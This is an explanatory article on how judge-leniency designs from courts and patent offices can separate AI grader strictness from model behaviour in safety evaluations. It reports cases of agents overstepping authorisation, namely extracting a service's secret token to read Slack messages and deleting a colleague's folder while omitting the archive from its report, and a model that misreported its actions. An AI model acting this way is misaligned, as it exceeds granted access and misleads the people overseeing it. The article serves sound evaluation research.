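# Separating Grader Effects from Model Behaviour with Judge-Leniency Research Designs

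## How a safety verdict is made and what can change it

A safety evaluation tests how often an AI model misbehaves, for example by deceiving its user or taking actions the user never authorised. Evaluators run the model on a set of tasks and keep a transcript of each response, or of each run if the model is an agent (a model that acts through tools such as a browser or a command line). A grader, which may be a person but is now commonly another AI model, reads each transcript and decides whether it shows misbehaviour. The published figure is often a flag rate, the share of transcripts that the grader marked as misbehaviour.

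A flag rate depends on the grader as well as the model. If it falls from 4% to 2% between one model and its successor, the successor may behave better, the grader may have become more lenient, or someone may have rewritten the rules the grader applies. The same problem arises in courts, patent offices and hospitals, where researchers have developed judge-leniency designs, which compare decision-makers who received comparable cases by chance. Much of the evidence on these designs comes from those fields, so applying it to AI graders is often an inference.

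Graded tests now help decide whether a model is released to the public. In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra after testing it. The tests found that the model could overstep what a user had asked for and misreport its own actions, according to IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026). Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the company had confirmed safety was the reason.

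### From one transcript to a published rate

Developers publish their test results in a system card. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers the model before GPT-6.1 Astra, estimates how that model would behave when OpenAI staff use it in Codex, the company's coding agent. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks, removed the last turn of each conversation, and had GPT-6 Astra generate a new one while another model simulated the tools. A monitor (here, an AI grader) then gave each transcript a category of misbehaviour and a severity from 0 to 4. OpenAI counted 34 transcripts (0.063%) at severity 3 or above, compared with 73 (0.135%) for the older model GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks.

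Several choices determine how the transcripts become those percentages. The first is the specification, the written rules that the grader applies. OpenAI defines severity 3 as misaligned behaviour that "a reasonable user would likely not anticipate and strongly object to". In one flagged case, a user had asked the model to investigate duplicate notifications. The model found a secret token in a running service's settings and used it to read Slack messages as that service. The request covered debugging, but nobody had explicitly permitted the model to extract a credential. To apply the rule, the monitor had to judge what a reasonable user expects from someone debugging.

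The severity cut-off is also part of the specification. GPT-6 Astra received flags at severity 1 or 2 on 13.62% of the tasks. If OpenAI had counted those as well, the headline rate would have been more than 200 times as high for the same transcripts. The comparison between models would have changed less. GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model, had such flags on 19.46% of tasks, so GPT-6 Astra's rate would have been about 30% lower, instead of the 53% lower that OpenAI reports for severity 3 and above.

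The verdict also depends on the grader and, when the grader is a model, on its prompt, which contains the instructions and evidence that the evaluators give it. OpenAI's monitor judged the model's chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before and between its actions. OpenAI notes that when a monitor sees only actions, honest mistakes and deliberate misbehaviour can be hard to tell apart. Replacing the grader can also change a score even if the model's behaviour stays the same. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) reports that the company had since made the grader for a multilingual test stricter, and that an earlier model would have scored around 3% lower under the new one. That test measured expertise, but a safety score can shift in the same way. When one version of GPT-5.2 did worse than its predecessor on a test of jailbreaks (prompts built to get round a model's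 refusals), OpenAI investigated and attributed some of the errors to "grader issues".

If several graders read each transcript, the evaluators also need a rule for combining the verdicts. Suppose three graders each have an independent 30% chance of flagging a transcript. The transcript will be counted as misbehaviour 66% of the time if one flag is enough, 22% of the time if a majority must flag it, and 3% of the time if all three must flag it.

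OpenAI warns readers of the GPT-6 Astra card that policies, graders and datasets change, so scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable with the new ones. Running both models through the same monitor, as OpenAI did with the Codex tasks, removes the most obvious problem but not a grader's bias towards one of the models. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, reviews studies in which model graders favoured their own model's answers, or longer answers regardless of quality.

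### Notation

Y(i,j,s,r) is the verdict grader j gives transcript i on repeat r under specification s, which sets the grading rules. Y is 1 if the grader flags the transcript and 0 if the grader passes it. The index r numbers the times the same grader grades the same transcript under the same rules. A model grader is defined by the model and its prompt, excluding any rules quoted in the prompt, so changing the rest of the prompt makes a new grader. A panel that votes by majority counts as a single grader.

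A reported rate is an average over all four indices. With I transcripts, J graders, S specifications and K repeats,

R = (sum of all the Y(i,j,s,r)) / (I × J × S × K).

A developer who runs one grader once under one set of rules has J = S = K = 1. The formula still holds, but only the transcripts vary, and R includes whatever is peculiar to that grader, those rules and that run. Testing more transcripts narrows the uncertainty about how this grader would treat further transcripts of the same kind, but it doesn't remove those peculiarities from R or show how another grader would have treated the transcripts.

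Let p(i,j,s) be the share of times grader j would flag transcript i over many repeated gradings. The grader's flag rate, F(j,s), is the average of p(i,j,s) over transcripts. A grader's leniency, L(j,s), is the average flag rate of all the graders minus the grader's own, on the same transcripts. If three graders flag 2%, 3% and 7% of a set, the average is 4%, and their leniencies are +2, +1 and −3 percentage points.

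### Four reasons for one disagreement

In an invented transcript, a user asks an agent to make room on a shared test server by clearing out "old files nobody needs". The agent finds a colleague's folder that nobody has opened for fourteen months. It copies the folder to an archive, deletes the original, and tells the user that it has freed 40 gigabytes. The archive appears in a log file, but the agent doesn't mention it to the user. Under the one-line specification, graders should flag the transcript if the agent went beyond what the user authorised. After reading it carefully, grader A flags it and grader B passes it.

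Grader B may simply be more lenient than grader A. They might agree about everything in the transcript, including that there is a 40% chance that the deletion went too far, but differ in how high that chance must be before they flag it. *Examiner and Judge Designs in Economics* (Chyn, Frandsen and Leslie, 2025) describes a bail judge who detains a defendant when the probability of misconduct reaches a threshold of b / (a + b + c), where a is the cost of releasing someone who goes on to offend, b is the cost of detaining someone who would not have, and c is the benefit of detaining someone who would have. In grading, a is the cost of missing real misbehaviour and b is the cost of a false alarm. For simplicity, suppose c is zero. If A thinks a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, A's threshold is 25%, and A flags the deletion. If B thinks they are equally bad, B's threshold is 50%,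 and B passes it. On this account, equally skilled graders can differ in leniency because they have different values.

Equal flag rates would rule that out, but A and B could still disagree about which transcripts to flag. For example, they might each flag 30 of the same 1,000 transcripts but have only 18 in common, because A is strict about deletions and lenient about incomplete reports, while B is the reverse. Disagreement that remains when graders have equal flag rates is called pattern disagreement. A published rate would not reveal it, since both graders would report 3%.

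A grader might fail a transcript one day and pass the same transcript the next. Repeat noise is this variation in one grader's verdicts on the same transcript. Both people and model graders produce it. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can lead to a different verdict. Wells's *On the Variability of Individual Judgment* gives an early example from psychology, in which a person who sorts the same shades of grey by brightness ten times does not produce the same order each time.

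The last possibility is that the rule doesn't settle the case, a problem called specification ambiguity, or indeterminacy among legal scholars. The user authorised the removal of files that nobody needs. The rule's one line about authorisation leaves open who decides whether a colleague needs a folder, and whether a deletion counts if the agent kept a copy. A and B may therefore each have applied the rule correctly.

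In all four situations the data are the same two numbers, a 1 from A and a 0 from B. To separate the causes, an evaluator needs more verdicts, and it helps to write a single verdict as a sum:

Y(i,j,s,r) = m(i,s) − L(j,s) + d(i,j,s) + e(i,j,s,r).

Here m(i,s) is the average of p(i,j,s) over the graders, L is leniency, and e is repeat noise. The pattern term, d, is how far this grader departs from the others on this transcript after allowing for leniency. Suppose A would flag the server transcript on 80% of repeats and B on 20%, so that m is 0.5. Suppose also that A's flag rate over all the transcripts is 20 points above B's. Then L is −0.1 for A and +0.1 for B, and leniency accounts for 20 of the 60 points between them. The remaining 40 are pattern disagreement, with d at +0.2 for A and −0.2 for B. A may still pass the transcript on any one repeat, and e accounts for that variation.

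Specification ambiguity has no separate term in the sum. If the rule leaves a gap and each grader fills it from habit, the gap adds to d. If B always resolves unclear rules in the agent's favour, the gap adds to L, and if a grader decides more or less at random, it adds to e. Verdicts under one specification can therefore show how much graders disagree, but not whether the rule left room for that disagreement. To find that out, somebody has to examine the rule, or change it and see whether the disagreement goes away.

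Researchers have used the other three terms both in courts and in AI. In *Sentencing Disparity*, McFatter (1986) had nine state judges, six from Louisiana and three from Texas, sentence the same offenders on two occasions. McFatter distinguished a judge's overall harshness or leniency, which corresponds to L, from idiosyncrasies about particular crimes, which correspond to d. Sentencing the same offenders twice provides the repeated judgments needed for e. Dubois and colleagues propose the same division for AI graders. Their statistical model has one effect for each grader, which shows who is strict, and another for each pairing of grader and item, which shows where graders disagree. They demonstrate the model on simulated scores, so their paper doesn't measure how large these effects are in practice.

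### Where the idea comes from

The court research goes back to *Individual Differences in the Sentencing Tendencies of Judges* (Gaudet, Harris and St. John, 1933, often cited as 1932), which collected 7,442 sentences that six judges in a New Jersey county had handed down over nine years. The judges rotated, so chance determined which of them sentenced a given prisoner.

| Judge | Cases | Imprisonment | Suspended sentence |
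| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,235 | 35.6% | 33.4% |
| 2 | 1,693 | 33.6% | 33.8% |
| 3 | 1,869 | 53.3% | 24.3% |
| 4 | 1,489 | 57.7% | 19.7% |
| 5 | 480 | 45.0% | 25.0% |
| 6 | 676 | 50.0% | 15.7% |

The argument depends on random assignment. If chance decides which judge gets each case, every judge should receive about the same mix of grave and minor cases, and the mixes should become more alike as the cases accumulate. A large gap between two judges' average sentences then has to come from the judges, even though no two prisoners were alike and nobody knew the right sentence for any of them. The same reasoning applies to transcripts and graders.

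Comparing judges who sat at the same time is safer than relying on the often-quoted gap between 33.6% and 57.7%, because rotation makes cases comparable only among judges sitting together, and the mix of crimes may have changed over nine years. Gaudet and colleagues mention that Judges 1, 2 and 3 sat together for a period of years. Judges 2 and 3 differ by 19.7 points, whereas chance would typically produce a gap of only one or two points with this many cases. Lawyers also told the researchers that some repeat offenders changed their plea to delay sentencing when a severe judge was sitting. If that happened often, the severe judges saw fewer repeat offenders than their colleagues, and the true difference between the judges was larger than the table shows. The researchers called their data "suggestive rather than conclusive".

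An experiment on school marks inspired the New Jersey sentencing study. In that experiment, 116 mathematics teachers each graded an identical copy of one geometry paper, and the marks ran from 28 to 92. With only one paper, the experiment can't show whether a teacher who gave 28 was strict in general, disliked this pupil's way of doing proofs, or was having a bad day. The New Jersey figures average over hundreds of cases per judge, so they show each judge's overall severity. But no two judges sentenced the same prisoner, so the figures can't show pattern disagreement, meaning differences in which cases each judge treats more harshly.

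Researchers have since used such differences to measure the decision-makers. In *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity*, Anderson, Kling and Stith compared US federal judges with comparable caseloads and found that in 1986–87, before national sentencing guidelines, the average sentences of two typical judges differed by about 17%, or 4.9 months. Gaudet and colleagues had earlier criticised a study that compared city and country offenders by how many had been sent to reformatories, because nobody had checked whether city and country judges were equally ready to send people there. A comparison of two AI models has the same flaw when a different grader scores each model.

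Differences between decision-makers can also show what their decisions cause. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár (2026), in *Leniency Designs*, explain this with patents. Firms that win a patent go on to file more applications than firms that don't, but they may have been stronger firms to begin with. Now let a coin decide whether a soft or a tough examiner handles each application. Suppose, to invent some figures, that the soft examiner grants 70% and the tough one 50%, and that their applicants later file 2.4 and 2.0 further applications on average. The two groups of firms are alike except for the examiner. If the examiner affects a firm only by granting or refusing the patent, and a grant has the same effect on every firm, the 20 extra grants per hundred firms explain the 40 extra applications, or two for each grant. Economists call the chance assignment an instrument. Chyn and colleagues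 count at least 136 studies of this kind, on subjects that include bail, bankruptcy, foster care and medical treatment. (In this literature a lenient decision-maker is one who grants a treatment more often. For AI graders, leniency here always means flagging less.)

AI evaluators have a large advantage over all these researchers because they can have the same transcript graded repeatedly. The New Jersey records contain a single verdict for each i, since one judge sentenced each prisoner once. An evaluator can send a transcript to any number of graders, under any number of specifications, and can send it back to a model grader that has no memory of the first reading.

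## One randomly assigned grader per transcript

Having several graders read every transcript is expensive, especially when the graders are people and the transcripts are agent runs with hundreds of steps. It is cheaper to assign each transcript to one randomly chosen grader. Courts and patent offices work roughly like this, and the measured results in this section come from them. The examples with AI graders use invented numbers.

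Economists analyse such data with examiner fixed effects, a regression that estimates a separate level for each decision-maker. Each grader gets an indicator variable equal to 1 for the transcripts that grader received and 0 for all others. If all the transcripts were randomly assigned across all the graders, the regression only reproduces each grader's flag rate, which can also be found by counting.

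The regression becomes useful when transcripts were randomly assigned to graders only within groups. Each such group is an assignment pool, a set of transcripts divided at random among a known set of graders. Suppose evaluators have 400 chats and 400 agent runs. Grader A mainly grades chats and grader B mainly grades agent runs, so a random number generator sends A three-quarters of the chats and one-quarter of the agent runs, and B the rest.

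| | Chats | Agent runs | All transcripts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grader A | 36 of 300 (12%) | 32 of 100 (32%) | 68 of 400 (17%) |
| Grader B | 8 of 100 (8%) | 84 of 300 (28%) | 92 of 400 (23%) |

B's overall rate is 6 points higher, yet A flags 4 points more than B in both pools. B simply received more agent runs, which both graders flag more often. To allow for this, the regression includes the pools:

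Y(i) = a(pool of i) + b(grader of i) + u(i).

Y(i) is the single verdict on transcript i, a is a level for each pool, b is a level for each grader, and u is the remainder. One grader must be the reference, with b set to zero, because adding a point to every a and subtracting a point from every b would leave the predictions unchanged. With A as the reference, least squares gives 12% for the chats, 32% for the agent runs and −4 points for B. The average flag rate is then 2 points below A's and 2 points above B's, so A's leniency is −2 and B's is +2. If the gap between A and B had differed between pools, the regression would have returned a weighted average of the gaps, with most weight on pools that are large and evenly divided between the two graders.

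Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues call the pool indicators "necessary controls" because the comparison is valid only with them. For patents, they use the examiner team and the year, because an application filed in 2003 could not have gone to someone hired in 2006.

### Comparing two models

Leaving graders out of the analysis can also make two AI models look different when they behave equally badly. Suppose the average grader would flag 20% of either model's transcripts. A strict team that flags 25% grades 1,000 transcripts from the first model, and a lenient team that flags 15% grades 1,000 from the second. The evaluators publish rates of 25% and 15%, which make the second model look much safer even though the whole 10-point gap comes from the teams.

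Regression can't correct this. The strict team graded every transcript from the first model and no others, so the model indicator and the team indicator are identical columns.

Randomising graders within each model removes the gap. If each team gets a random half of each model's transcripts, then for each model the strict team flags 125 of its 500 and the lenient team flags 75 of its 500, for a total of 200 flags, or 20%. The split doesn't have to be even. If the strict team received 60% of the first model's transcripts and 40% of the second's, the raw rates would be 21% and 19%, and a regression with indicators for model and team would attribute the 2-point difference to the teams. The 20% still depends on which graders were on the panel.

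Randomisation can expose a grader's bias towards one of the models, but doesn't remove it. If most graders find a misbehaviour rate 8 percentage points higher in the first model, and one grader with comparable transcripts finds no difference, that grader is treating the models differently than the other graders do. The rates don't show whether this grader is biased or has noticed something the rest missed.

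### Checking that chance decided

Evaluators who assign transcripts with a random number generator know that the assignment was random, but anyone analysing existing verdicts has to check this, usually with a balance test. The test compares the transcripts that different graders received on features fixed before grading, such as length, task type and which model produced them.

Chyn and colleagues describe two ways to check for imbalances. An analyst can regress the decision-makers' rates on the features of their cases, or regress each feature on indicators for the decision-makers. The first is better at detecting imbalances that correlate with strictness, but the second can also detect imbalances that don't. The second seems safer for measuring graders. Suppose graders A and B both flag 20% of their transcripts, but A received much longer transcripts, and long transcripts contain more misbehaviour.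 A is then more lenient, but the first check would find nothing because the two rates are equal.

In the second version, with many decision-makers, the standard F-test of whether their indicators matter is not valid, as Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues warn. An evaluator can instead reshuffle the assignments within each pool by computer a few thousand times and count how often chance produces an imbalance as large as the real one.

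Graders who choose their own transcripts can fail such a test badly. Suppose every grader would flag 10% of short transcripts and 30% of long ones. One grader picks a set that is 80% short and flags 14% overall. Another takes the rest, of which only 20% are short, and flags 26%. Their flag rates differ by 12 points even though they apply the same standard. A balance test on length would reveal the problem, and adding length to the regression would fix it. It is harder to correct for a grader who reads the first page and hands back anything that looks difficult, because nobody has recorded "looks difficult" as a feature. Evaluators can at least log every transcript that a grader declines.

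Assigning judges by shift causes a different problem, because cases from the same shift can resemble one another. In Miami-Dade County, one bail judge hears all the cases in a crime category on a given weekend day, and the judges rotate. Chyn and colleagues analysed 91,282 of these hearings before 146 judges. They left out weekday hearings, which a single judge handled, and compared judges only within the same type of court, year and day of the week. Defendant and case characteristics did not jointly predict the judge's leniency, which supports the claim that the rotation was as good as random. But the rotation assigned whole days to judges, and people arrested on the same day can be similar, for instance because of where the police were patrolling. An analyst therefore learns less about a judge from 200 hearings held over ten days than from 200 separately assigned hearings.

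A grading team that gives each day's transcripts to one person has the same problem. It is worse if the same person always works nights and the new model's runs always arrive at night, because chance then plays no part in who grades the new model.

### Specialists in the patent office

Specialisation is harder to rule out, as a long argument about US patent examiners illustrates. The patent office sends each application to an art unit, a team of examiners covering one area of technology, and a supervisor there assigns it to one examiner. Lemley and Sampat (2012), in *Examiner Characteristics and Patent Office Outcomes*, interviewed about two dozen current and former examiners and supervisors. Most supervisors assigned applications by the last digit of the serial number. A minority gave the oldest waiting application to whoever had just finished one. The second method gives fast examiners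 more applications, but neither method depends on how strong an application is.

In *Patent Examiner Specialization*, Righi and Simcoe (2018) used data on 2.7 million applications and 12,338 examiners to test whether, within each art unit and year, applications in a given technology subclass were spread randomly across examiners. About 25% of the tests rejected random assignment at the 1% significance level, compared with the roughly 1% expected if assignment were random. Specialisation was stronger in chemistry and biotechnology than in computing. Even within a subclass, applications with similar wording were more likely to go to the same examiner.

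Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, by contrast, found no imbalance at the 1% level in any of the eight characteristics they checked across 32,514 first-time patent applications from startups. These characteristics included earlier venture capital funding and whether the European office granted the same patent. The two results are compatible because Righi and Simcoe's tests detect any departure from chance, whereas this one detects only differences between the applications that lenient and strict examiners receive. For example, Righi and Simcoe's tests can detect that an examiner specialises in batteries even if that examiner doesn't get the better battery applications.

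That may be enough for a study of what patents do to companies. It is less reassuring for a comparison of two examiners, where any difference in their applications can look like a difference in strictness. Sampat and Williams (2015), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, responded to the specialisation finding by comparing examiners only within the same art unit, year and subclass. Their estimates barely changed, but they studied patents on human genes and had little evidence on how far this holds elsewhere.

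An AI evaluator can avoid most of this dispute by using a random number to choose each transcript's grader and recording the pool of eligible graders. If some graders must specialise, for example because only they can read the code in an agent run, they form their own pool.

### How far examiners differ

Lemley and Sampat followed patent applications filed in January 2001 until June 2008. By then 9,846 of them had reached a final outcome, and the patent office had granted 72%. The regression had indicators for the art unit and for the examiner's years at the office. Compared with examiners who had no more than a year's experience, those with two to four years had a grant rate 5.7 percentage points higher, those with five to seven years 11.0 points higher, and those with eight or more 11.2 points higher. Among successful applications, the most experienced group was also 13 percentage points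 more likely to have granted the patent without a single rejection.

Applicants had also filed 2,761 of the applications at the European Patent Office, which allows a further check. Experienced and inexperienced American examiners did not differ significantly on applications the European office granted, but the experienced ones were more likely to grant those it refused. One would expect this pattern if examiners agree about strong applications and set different thresholds for weak ones. Lemley and Sampat are reluctant to treat the European decisions as correct, so the comparison doesn't show which group was right.

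Specialisation probably doesn't explain the 11 points. Righi and Simcoe found that examiners become more specialised with time at the office, and that more specialised examiners grant less often, by about 3 points for each standard deviation of specialisation. Together, these would narrow the gap between experienced and new examiners. Experience may not cause the gap either, because it wasn't randomly assigned and strict examiners may have left the office sooner. The 11 points are best read as a difference between two groups of examiners who received similar applications.

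These data would not support a ranking of individual examiners. They cover 2,797 examiners, with an average of about 3.5 applications each. With so few applications per examiner and an overall grant rate of 72%, individual grant rates would have a standard deviation of about 24 percentage points even if every examiner applied the same standard.

### Correcting for sampling noise

The same luck affects any panel of graders, and an evaluator can estimate how much of the spread it accounts for. Suppose ten graders each receive 200 randomly chosen transcripts, and their average flag rate is 20%. If a grader's true rate is p, the rate observed on n transcripts has a sampling variance of p(1 − p)/n. Here that is

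0.20 × 0.80 / 200 = 0.0008,

a standard deviation of 2.8 points. So ten identical graders would still show rates scattered between perhaps 15% and 25%.

Now suppose the ten observed rates have a variance of 0.0036, a standard deviation of 6 points. Chance in the draw of transcripts is unrelated to how strict a grader is, so the two sources of variance add up, and the evaluator can subtract one from the total:

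true variance = 0.0036 − 0.0008 = 0.0028.

The square root is 0.053, so the graders' true rates have a standard deviation of about 5.3 points.

With only ten graders, that figure is rough. If the graders' true rates follow a bell curve, a 95% confidence interval for their standard deviation runs from roughly 3 to 11 points. The differences are still real, because identical graders would produce a spread this wide less than once in 100,000 attempts.

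The evaluator may also want a better estimate for each grader. Someone who flagged 32% of 200 transcripts is probably strict, but probably also drew a slightly bad batch, because the most extreme rates in any group tend to owe something to luck. A sensible estimate therefore lies between 32% and the group's average:

estimate = average + w × (observed rate − average).

The question is how large w should be. Call the true variance V and the sampling variance S. The estimate goes wrong in two ways. It pulls the grader's real difference towards the average, which adds (1 − w)² × V to the expected squared error, and it keeps part of the noise, which adds w² × S. Setting the derivative of the total to zero gives −2(1 − w)V + 2wS = 0, and so

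w = V / (V + S) = 0.0028 / 0.0036 = 0.78.

The grader at 32% is 12 points above the average. Multiplying that gap by 0.78 leaves 9.3 points, so the estimate is about 29%. With only 20 transcripts per grader, S would be ten times as large, w would fall to 0.26, and the estimate for the same grader would be 23%.

This method is called empirical Bayes, and w is the shrinkage factor. It is Bayesian because it combines evidence about one grader with a prior expectation, and empirical because that expectation comes from the other graders' data. *Empirical Bayes Methods in Labor Economics* (Walters, 2024) sets out the steps for schools, employers and judges, and the formulas above are the simplest case it covers.

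Shrinkage reduces the total error over the panel, and in the example the average squared error falls by 22%. But it can make the estimate for an individual grader worse. If the grader's true rate is 32%, shrinkage raises the typical error from 3.3 points to 3.7, because it pulls an unusual grader's estimate towards those of their colleagues. Walters notes that an analyst who cares about one case might reasonably prefer the raw figure. An evaluator adjusting all ten graders' results should use shrinkage. An evaluator deciding whether to dismiss the grader at 32% might do better to collect more verdicts from that grader.

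Shrunken estimates also understate how much graders differ. In the example, their standard deviation is 4.7 points, compared with 6.0 for the raw rates and 5.3 for the estimated true rates.

The simple formula makes two assumptions worth checking in safety work. The first is that a grader's true rate is unrelated to its sampling variance. Walters warns that the formula can perform poorly when the two are related, as they always are for flag rates. At 200 transcripts, a rate of 8% has a sampling variance of 0.0004, and a rate of 32% has 0.0011. The second assumption is that each grader's rate follows a bell curve, which requires a reasonable number of flags. At the 0.063% rate that OpenAI reported for severe misbehaviour by GPT-6 Astra, a grader would have to read about 16,000 transcripts to expect ten flags. For behaviour that rare, evaluators would need to give graders a set of transcripts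 with a higher share of suspicious cases, and the measured leniencies would apply to that set.

Assigning graders by shift also changes the calculation. Suppose each grader's 200 transcripts came in ten shifts of 20, and verdicts within a shift have a correlation of 0.1. The sampling variance is then 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times as large, or 0.0023. The estimated true spread falls from 5.3 points to 3.6, even though the observed rates are the same.

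If a decision-maker's past approval rate contained no noise, and they applied the same standard to new cases, a rate 10 points higher should mean 10 points more approvals among the new cases. Sampat and Williams measured patent examiners' grant rates on applications unrelated to human genes, then compared them with the same examiners' decisions on gene applications. They required at least ten applications per examiner, since smaller numbers would exaggerate the spread. Examiners with a 10-point higher grant rate granted 8.8 points more of the gene patents. In the Miami bail data, a 10-point higher estimated release rate was associated with only 3 points more releases, although every judge had heard at least 200 cases. Chyn and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the limited number of shifts per judge. For the patent examiners, the 1.2-point shortfall could be noise, or some examiners may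 judge genes differently from other inventions.

### Graders who never share a pool

A regression with pool indicators compares graders only with others in their own pool. It can still rank two graders who never share one, provided that a third grader connects them. Suppose A and B grade coding tasks, while B and C grade web-browsing tasks:

| | Coding tasks | Browsing tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
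| Grader A | 30% | – |
| Grader B | 20% | 35% |
| Grader C | – | 30% |

A and C both flag 30%, but A is 15 points stricter because A flags 10 points more than B on the coding tasks and B flags 5 points more than C on the browsing tasks. Economists call a group of decision-makers linked by such comparisons a connected set. The chain of comparisons can be longer, and the regression estimates all the differences at once.

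Each link adds noise. With 200 transcripts in each cell of the table, the standard error of the 15-point difference is 6.4 points. If A and C had each graded 200 transcripts from the same pool, with similar rates, the standard error would be 4.6 points.

The chain also depends on B being equally strict, relative to the other graders, in both pools. If B is 10 points more lenient on code than on browsing, for reasons A and C don't share, the true difference between A and C is 5 points. The table can't show this, because only B graded in both pools. A second grader who worked in both would provide a check, since the two chains should give the same answer apart from noise.

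Graders can't be compared across sets that have no link between them. The two teams that each graded a different model formed two such sets, so no regression could separate their 10-point gap into grader leniency and model behaviour. Having a few graders from each team also grade randomly assigned transcripts from the other model would have linked the sets.

### Equal rates and different verdicts

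This design yields only one verdict per transcript, so it can show how often each grader flags but not how often two graders would disagree on the same transcript, however many transcripts the evaluators collect. Suppose grader A's true flag rate is 25% and grader B's is 15%. If both read the same 1,000 transcripts, A would flag 250 and B would flag 150. They would disagree on 100 transcripts if A flagged everything B did, and on 400 if they had no flags in common. The evaluators would expect to see rates of 25% and 15% in either case.

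Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues make the same point about patents, where two examiners never decide the same application, so nobody can directly check whether they would rank applications alike. Splitting the data by type of transcript helps a little. Random assignment within each type will show if A flags more deletions than B while B flags more incomplete reports than A, but it won't show disagreements within a type.

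Collecting only one verdict per transcript also hides repeat noise. One grader might flag the same 200 transcripts out of 1,000 every time, while another flags each transcript with a 20% chance, largely regardless of its content. Both would have a flag rate of 20% and the same sampling variance of 0.0008. To tell them apart, an evaluator has to send some transcripts out a second time.

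## What a verdict causes, and what unreviewed transcripts hide

When a grader flags a transcript, the company usually acts on it, for example by passing it to a senior reviewer, retraining the model or banning the user's account. Ordinary records rarely show whether these measures work, because graders flag the worst transcripts. If flagged agents go on misbehaving more than the rest, the measures may have failed, or they may have improved agents that were worse to begin with.

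When transcripts are assigned to graders at random, some get flagged only because they went to a strict grader. An evaluator can therefore use grader strictness as an instrument to estimate what a flag causes, as economists do with patent examiners. The estimate doesn't measure how often the model misbehaves or whether the flags were correct. No published study appears to have used this method on the graders of AI safety tests, so the AI examples here are invented.

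Suppose a company runs 20,000 copies of an agent, one per customer, each with its own standing instructions. It randomly assigns one transcript from each copy to a strict or a lenient grading team. If the team flags the transcript, an engineer rewrites that copy's instructions. A month later, a separate panel checks whether each copy has misbehaved since, without knowing which team graded it.

| | Strict team | Lenient team |
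| --- | --- | --- |
| Transcripts graded | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Flagged | 3,000 (30%) | 2,000 (20%) |
| Copies that later misbehaved | 400 (4.0%) | 450 (4.5%) |

The strict team's 1,000 extra flags came with 50 fewer misbehaving copies, or 5 for every hundred flags:

effect of a flag = (4.0 − 4.5) / (30 − 20) = −0.05, or −5 percentage points.

Comparing flagged copies with unflagged ones could give the opposite answer. The table is consistent with 8% of all flagged copies and 3% of all unflagged copies misbehaving later, which would make a flag appear to raise misbehaviour by 5 percentage points.

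The −5 applies only to transcripts the teams would disagree about. If the strict team flags everything the lenient team would, both teams would flag 20% of the transcripts, neither would flag 70%, and only the strict team would flag the other 10%. Economists call this 10% the compliers, and the estimate a local average treatment effect. Rewriting the instructions of the worst agents might do more good or less, but these data can't show which, because both teams flag those agents.

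The evaluator can still find out what kinds of transcripts the compliers are. If flagged deletions make up 12% of the strict team's transcripts and 7% of the lenient team's, then deletions account for 5 of the 10 extra points, or half of the compliers. In the patent data, Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues estimated that the European office had approved 20% of the compliers' applications, compared with 37% of all the applications filed there. That would fit the idea that examiners disagree mostly about weaker applications, but the difference isn't statistically significant.

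The estimate is also noisy. The half-point difference in later misbehaviour has a standard error of 0.29 points, so dividing by a 10-point difference in flag rates gives the estimate a standard error of 2.9 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from −10.6 to +0.6, so even with 20,000 transcripts we can't rule out that the rewrites had no effect.

### What has to be true

The calculation relies on random assignment, exclusion and monotonicity. Random assignment fails if a cheap model reads everything first and forwards the difficult transcripts to a stronger one. The stronger grader then has a high flag rate and is assigned agents that were already worse. Random assignment also fails if the company replaces the grader and updates the agents in the same week, and an analyst compares the weeks before and after.

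Exclusion means that the grader affects the later outcome only through the verdict. Chyn and colleagues give the example of a bail judge who also decides whether a defendant gets a court-appointed lawyer. If the lawyer affects the outcome, comparing strict and lenient judges mixes the effect of detention with the effect of the lawyer. Coulibaly, Hsu and colleagues point out in *A Sharp Test for the Judge Leniency Design* (2024) that trial judges also set fines, community service and sentence lengths, any of which may change what a defendant does later.

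Model graders often write a critique with the verdict, which creates the same problem. Suppose the strict team writes more detailed critiques, including for transcripts it passes, and engineers act on them. If the critiques alone lower later misbehaviour by 0.3 points across the strict team's copies, flags account for only 0.2 of the 0.5 points, and the true effect of a flag is −2 points. Dividing by the small difference in flag rates multiplies the 0.3-point error by ten. The company could avoid this by giving engineers only the verdict, or by having one other model write all the critiques.

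The same grader shouldn't measure the later outcome either. A strict grader would also find more misbehaviour at the follow-up, which could hide the benefit of the extra flags.

The design cannot measure the effect of retraining if the company uses all the flags to retrain one shared model, because every customer then receives that model, whichever team graded their transcript. Later misbehaviour would be the same in both groups and the estimated effect would be zero, even if retraining had halved the rate. The instrument works for interventions that affect one account or one copy of the model at a time. To study retraining, the company would have to train a separate model on each team's verdicts.

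Monotonicity means that a stricter grader flags everything a more lenient one would flag. It amounts to assuming that all graders rank the transcripts in the same order and differ only in where they draw the line. Pattern disagreement violates the assumption, and so do mistakes, as with radiologists who differ in skill. Suppose the strict team flags 15% of transcripts that the lenient team would pass, while the lenient team flags 5% that the strict team would pass. The rates still differ by 10 points. If a flag lowers later misbehaviour by 2 points among the 15% and by 8 points among the 5%, the estimate is

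(15 × (−2) − 5 × (−8)) / 10 = +1 point.

Every flag helped, yet flags appear to do harm.

Random variation between repeated gradings of the same transcript is less dangerous. A model grader may by chance pass a transcript that a more lenient grader flags, but this doesn't produce negative weights as long as the stricter grader is at least as likely as the lenient one to flag each transcript.

With more than two graders, a weaker condition is enough, which *Judging Judge Fixed Effects* (Frandsen, Lefgren and Leslie, 2023) calls average monotonicity. For each transcript, the graders who would flag it must on average be stricter than those who would pass it. Two graders may then each flag transcripts that the other would pass, as long as the condition still holds across the whole panel. The estimate is then a weighted average of the effects on different transcripts, with no negative weights.

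Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues cite work by Henrik Sigstad on how badly judges violate monotonicity in courts where several judges decide the same case. The judges often ranked cases differently, but not enough to cause a large bias in judge-leniency estimates. AI graders may disagree in other ways, which evaluators can check by having several graders read a sample of the same transcripts.

### Many graders with few transcripts each

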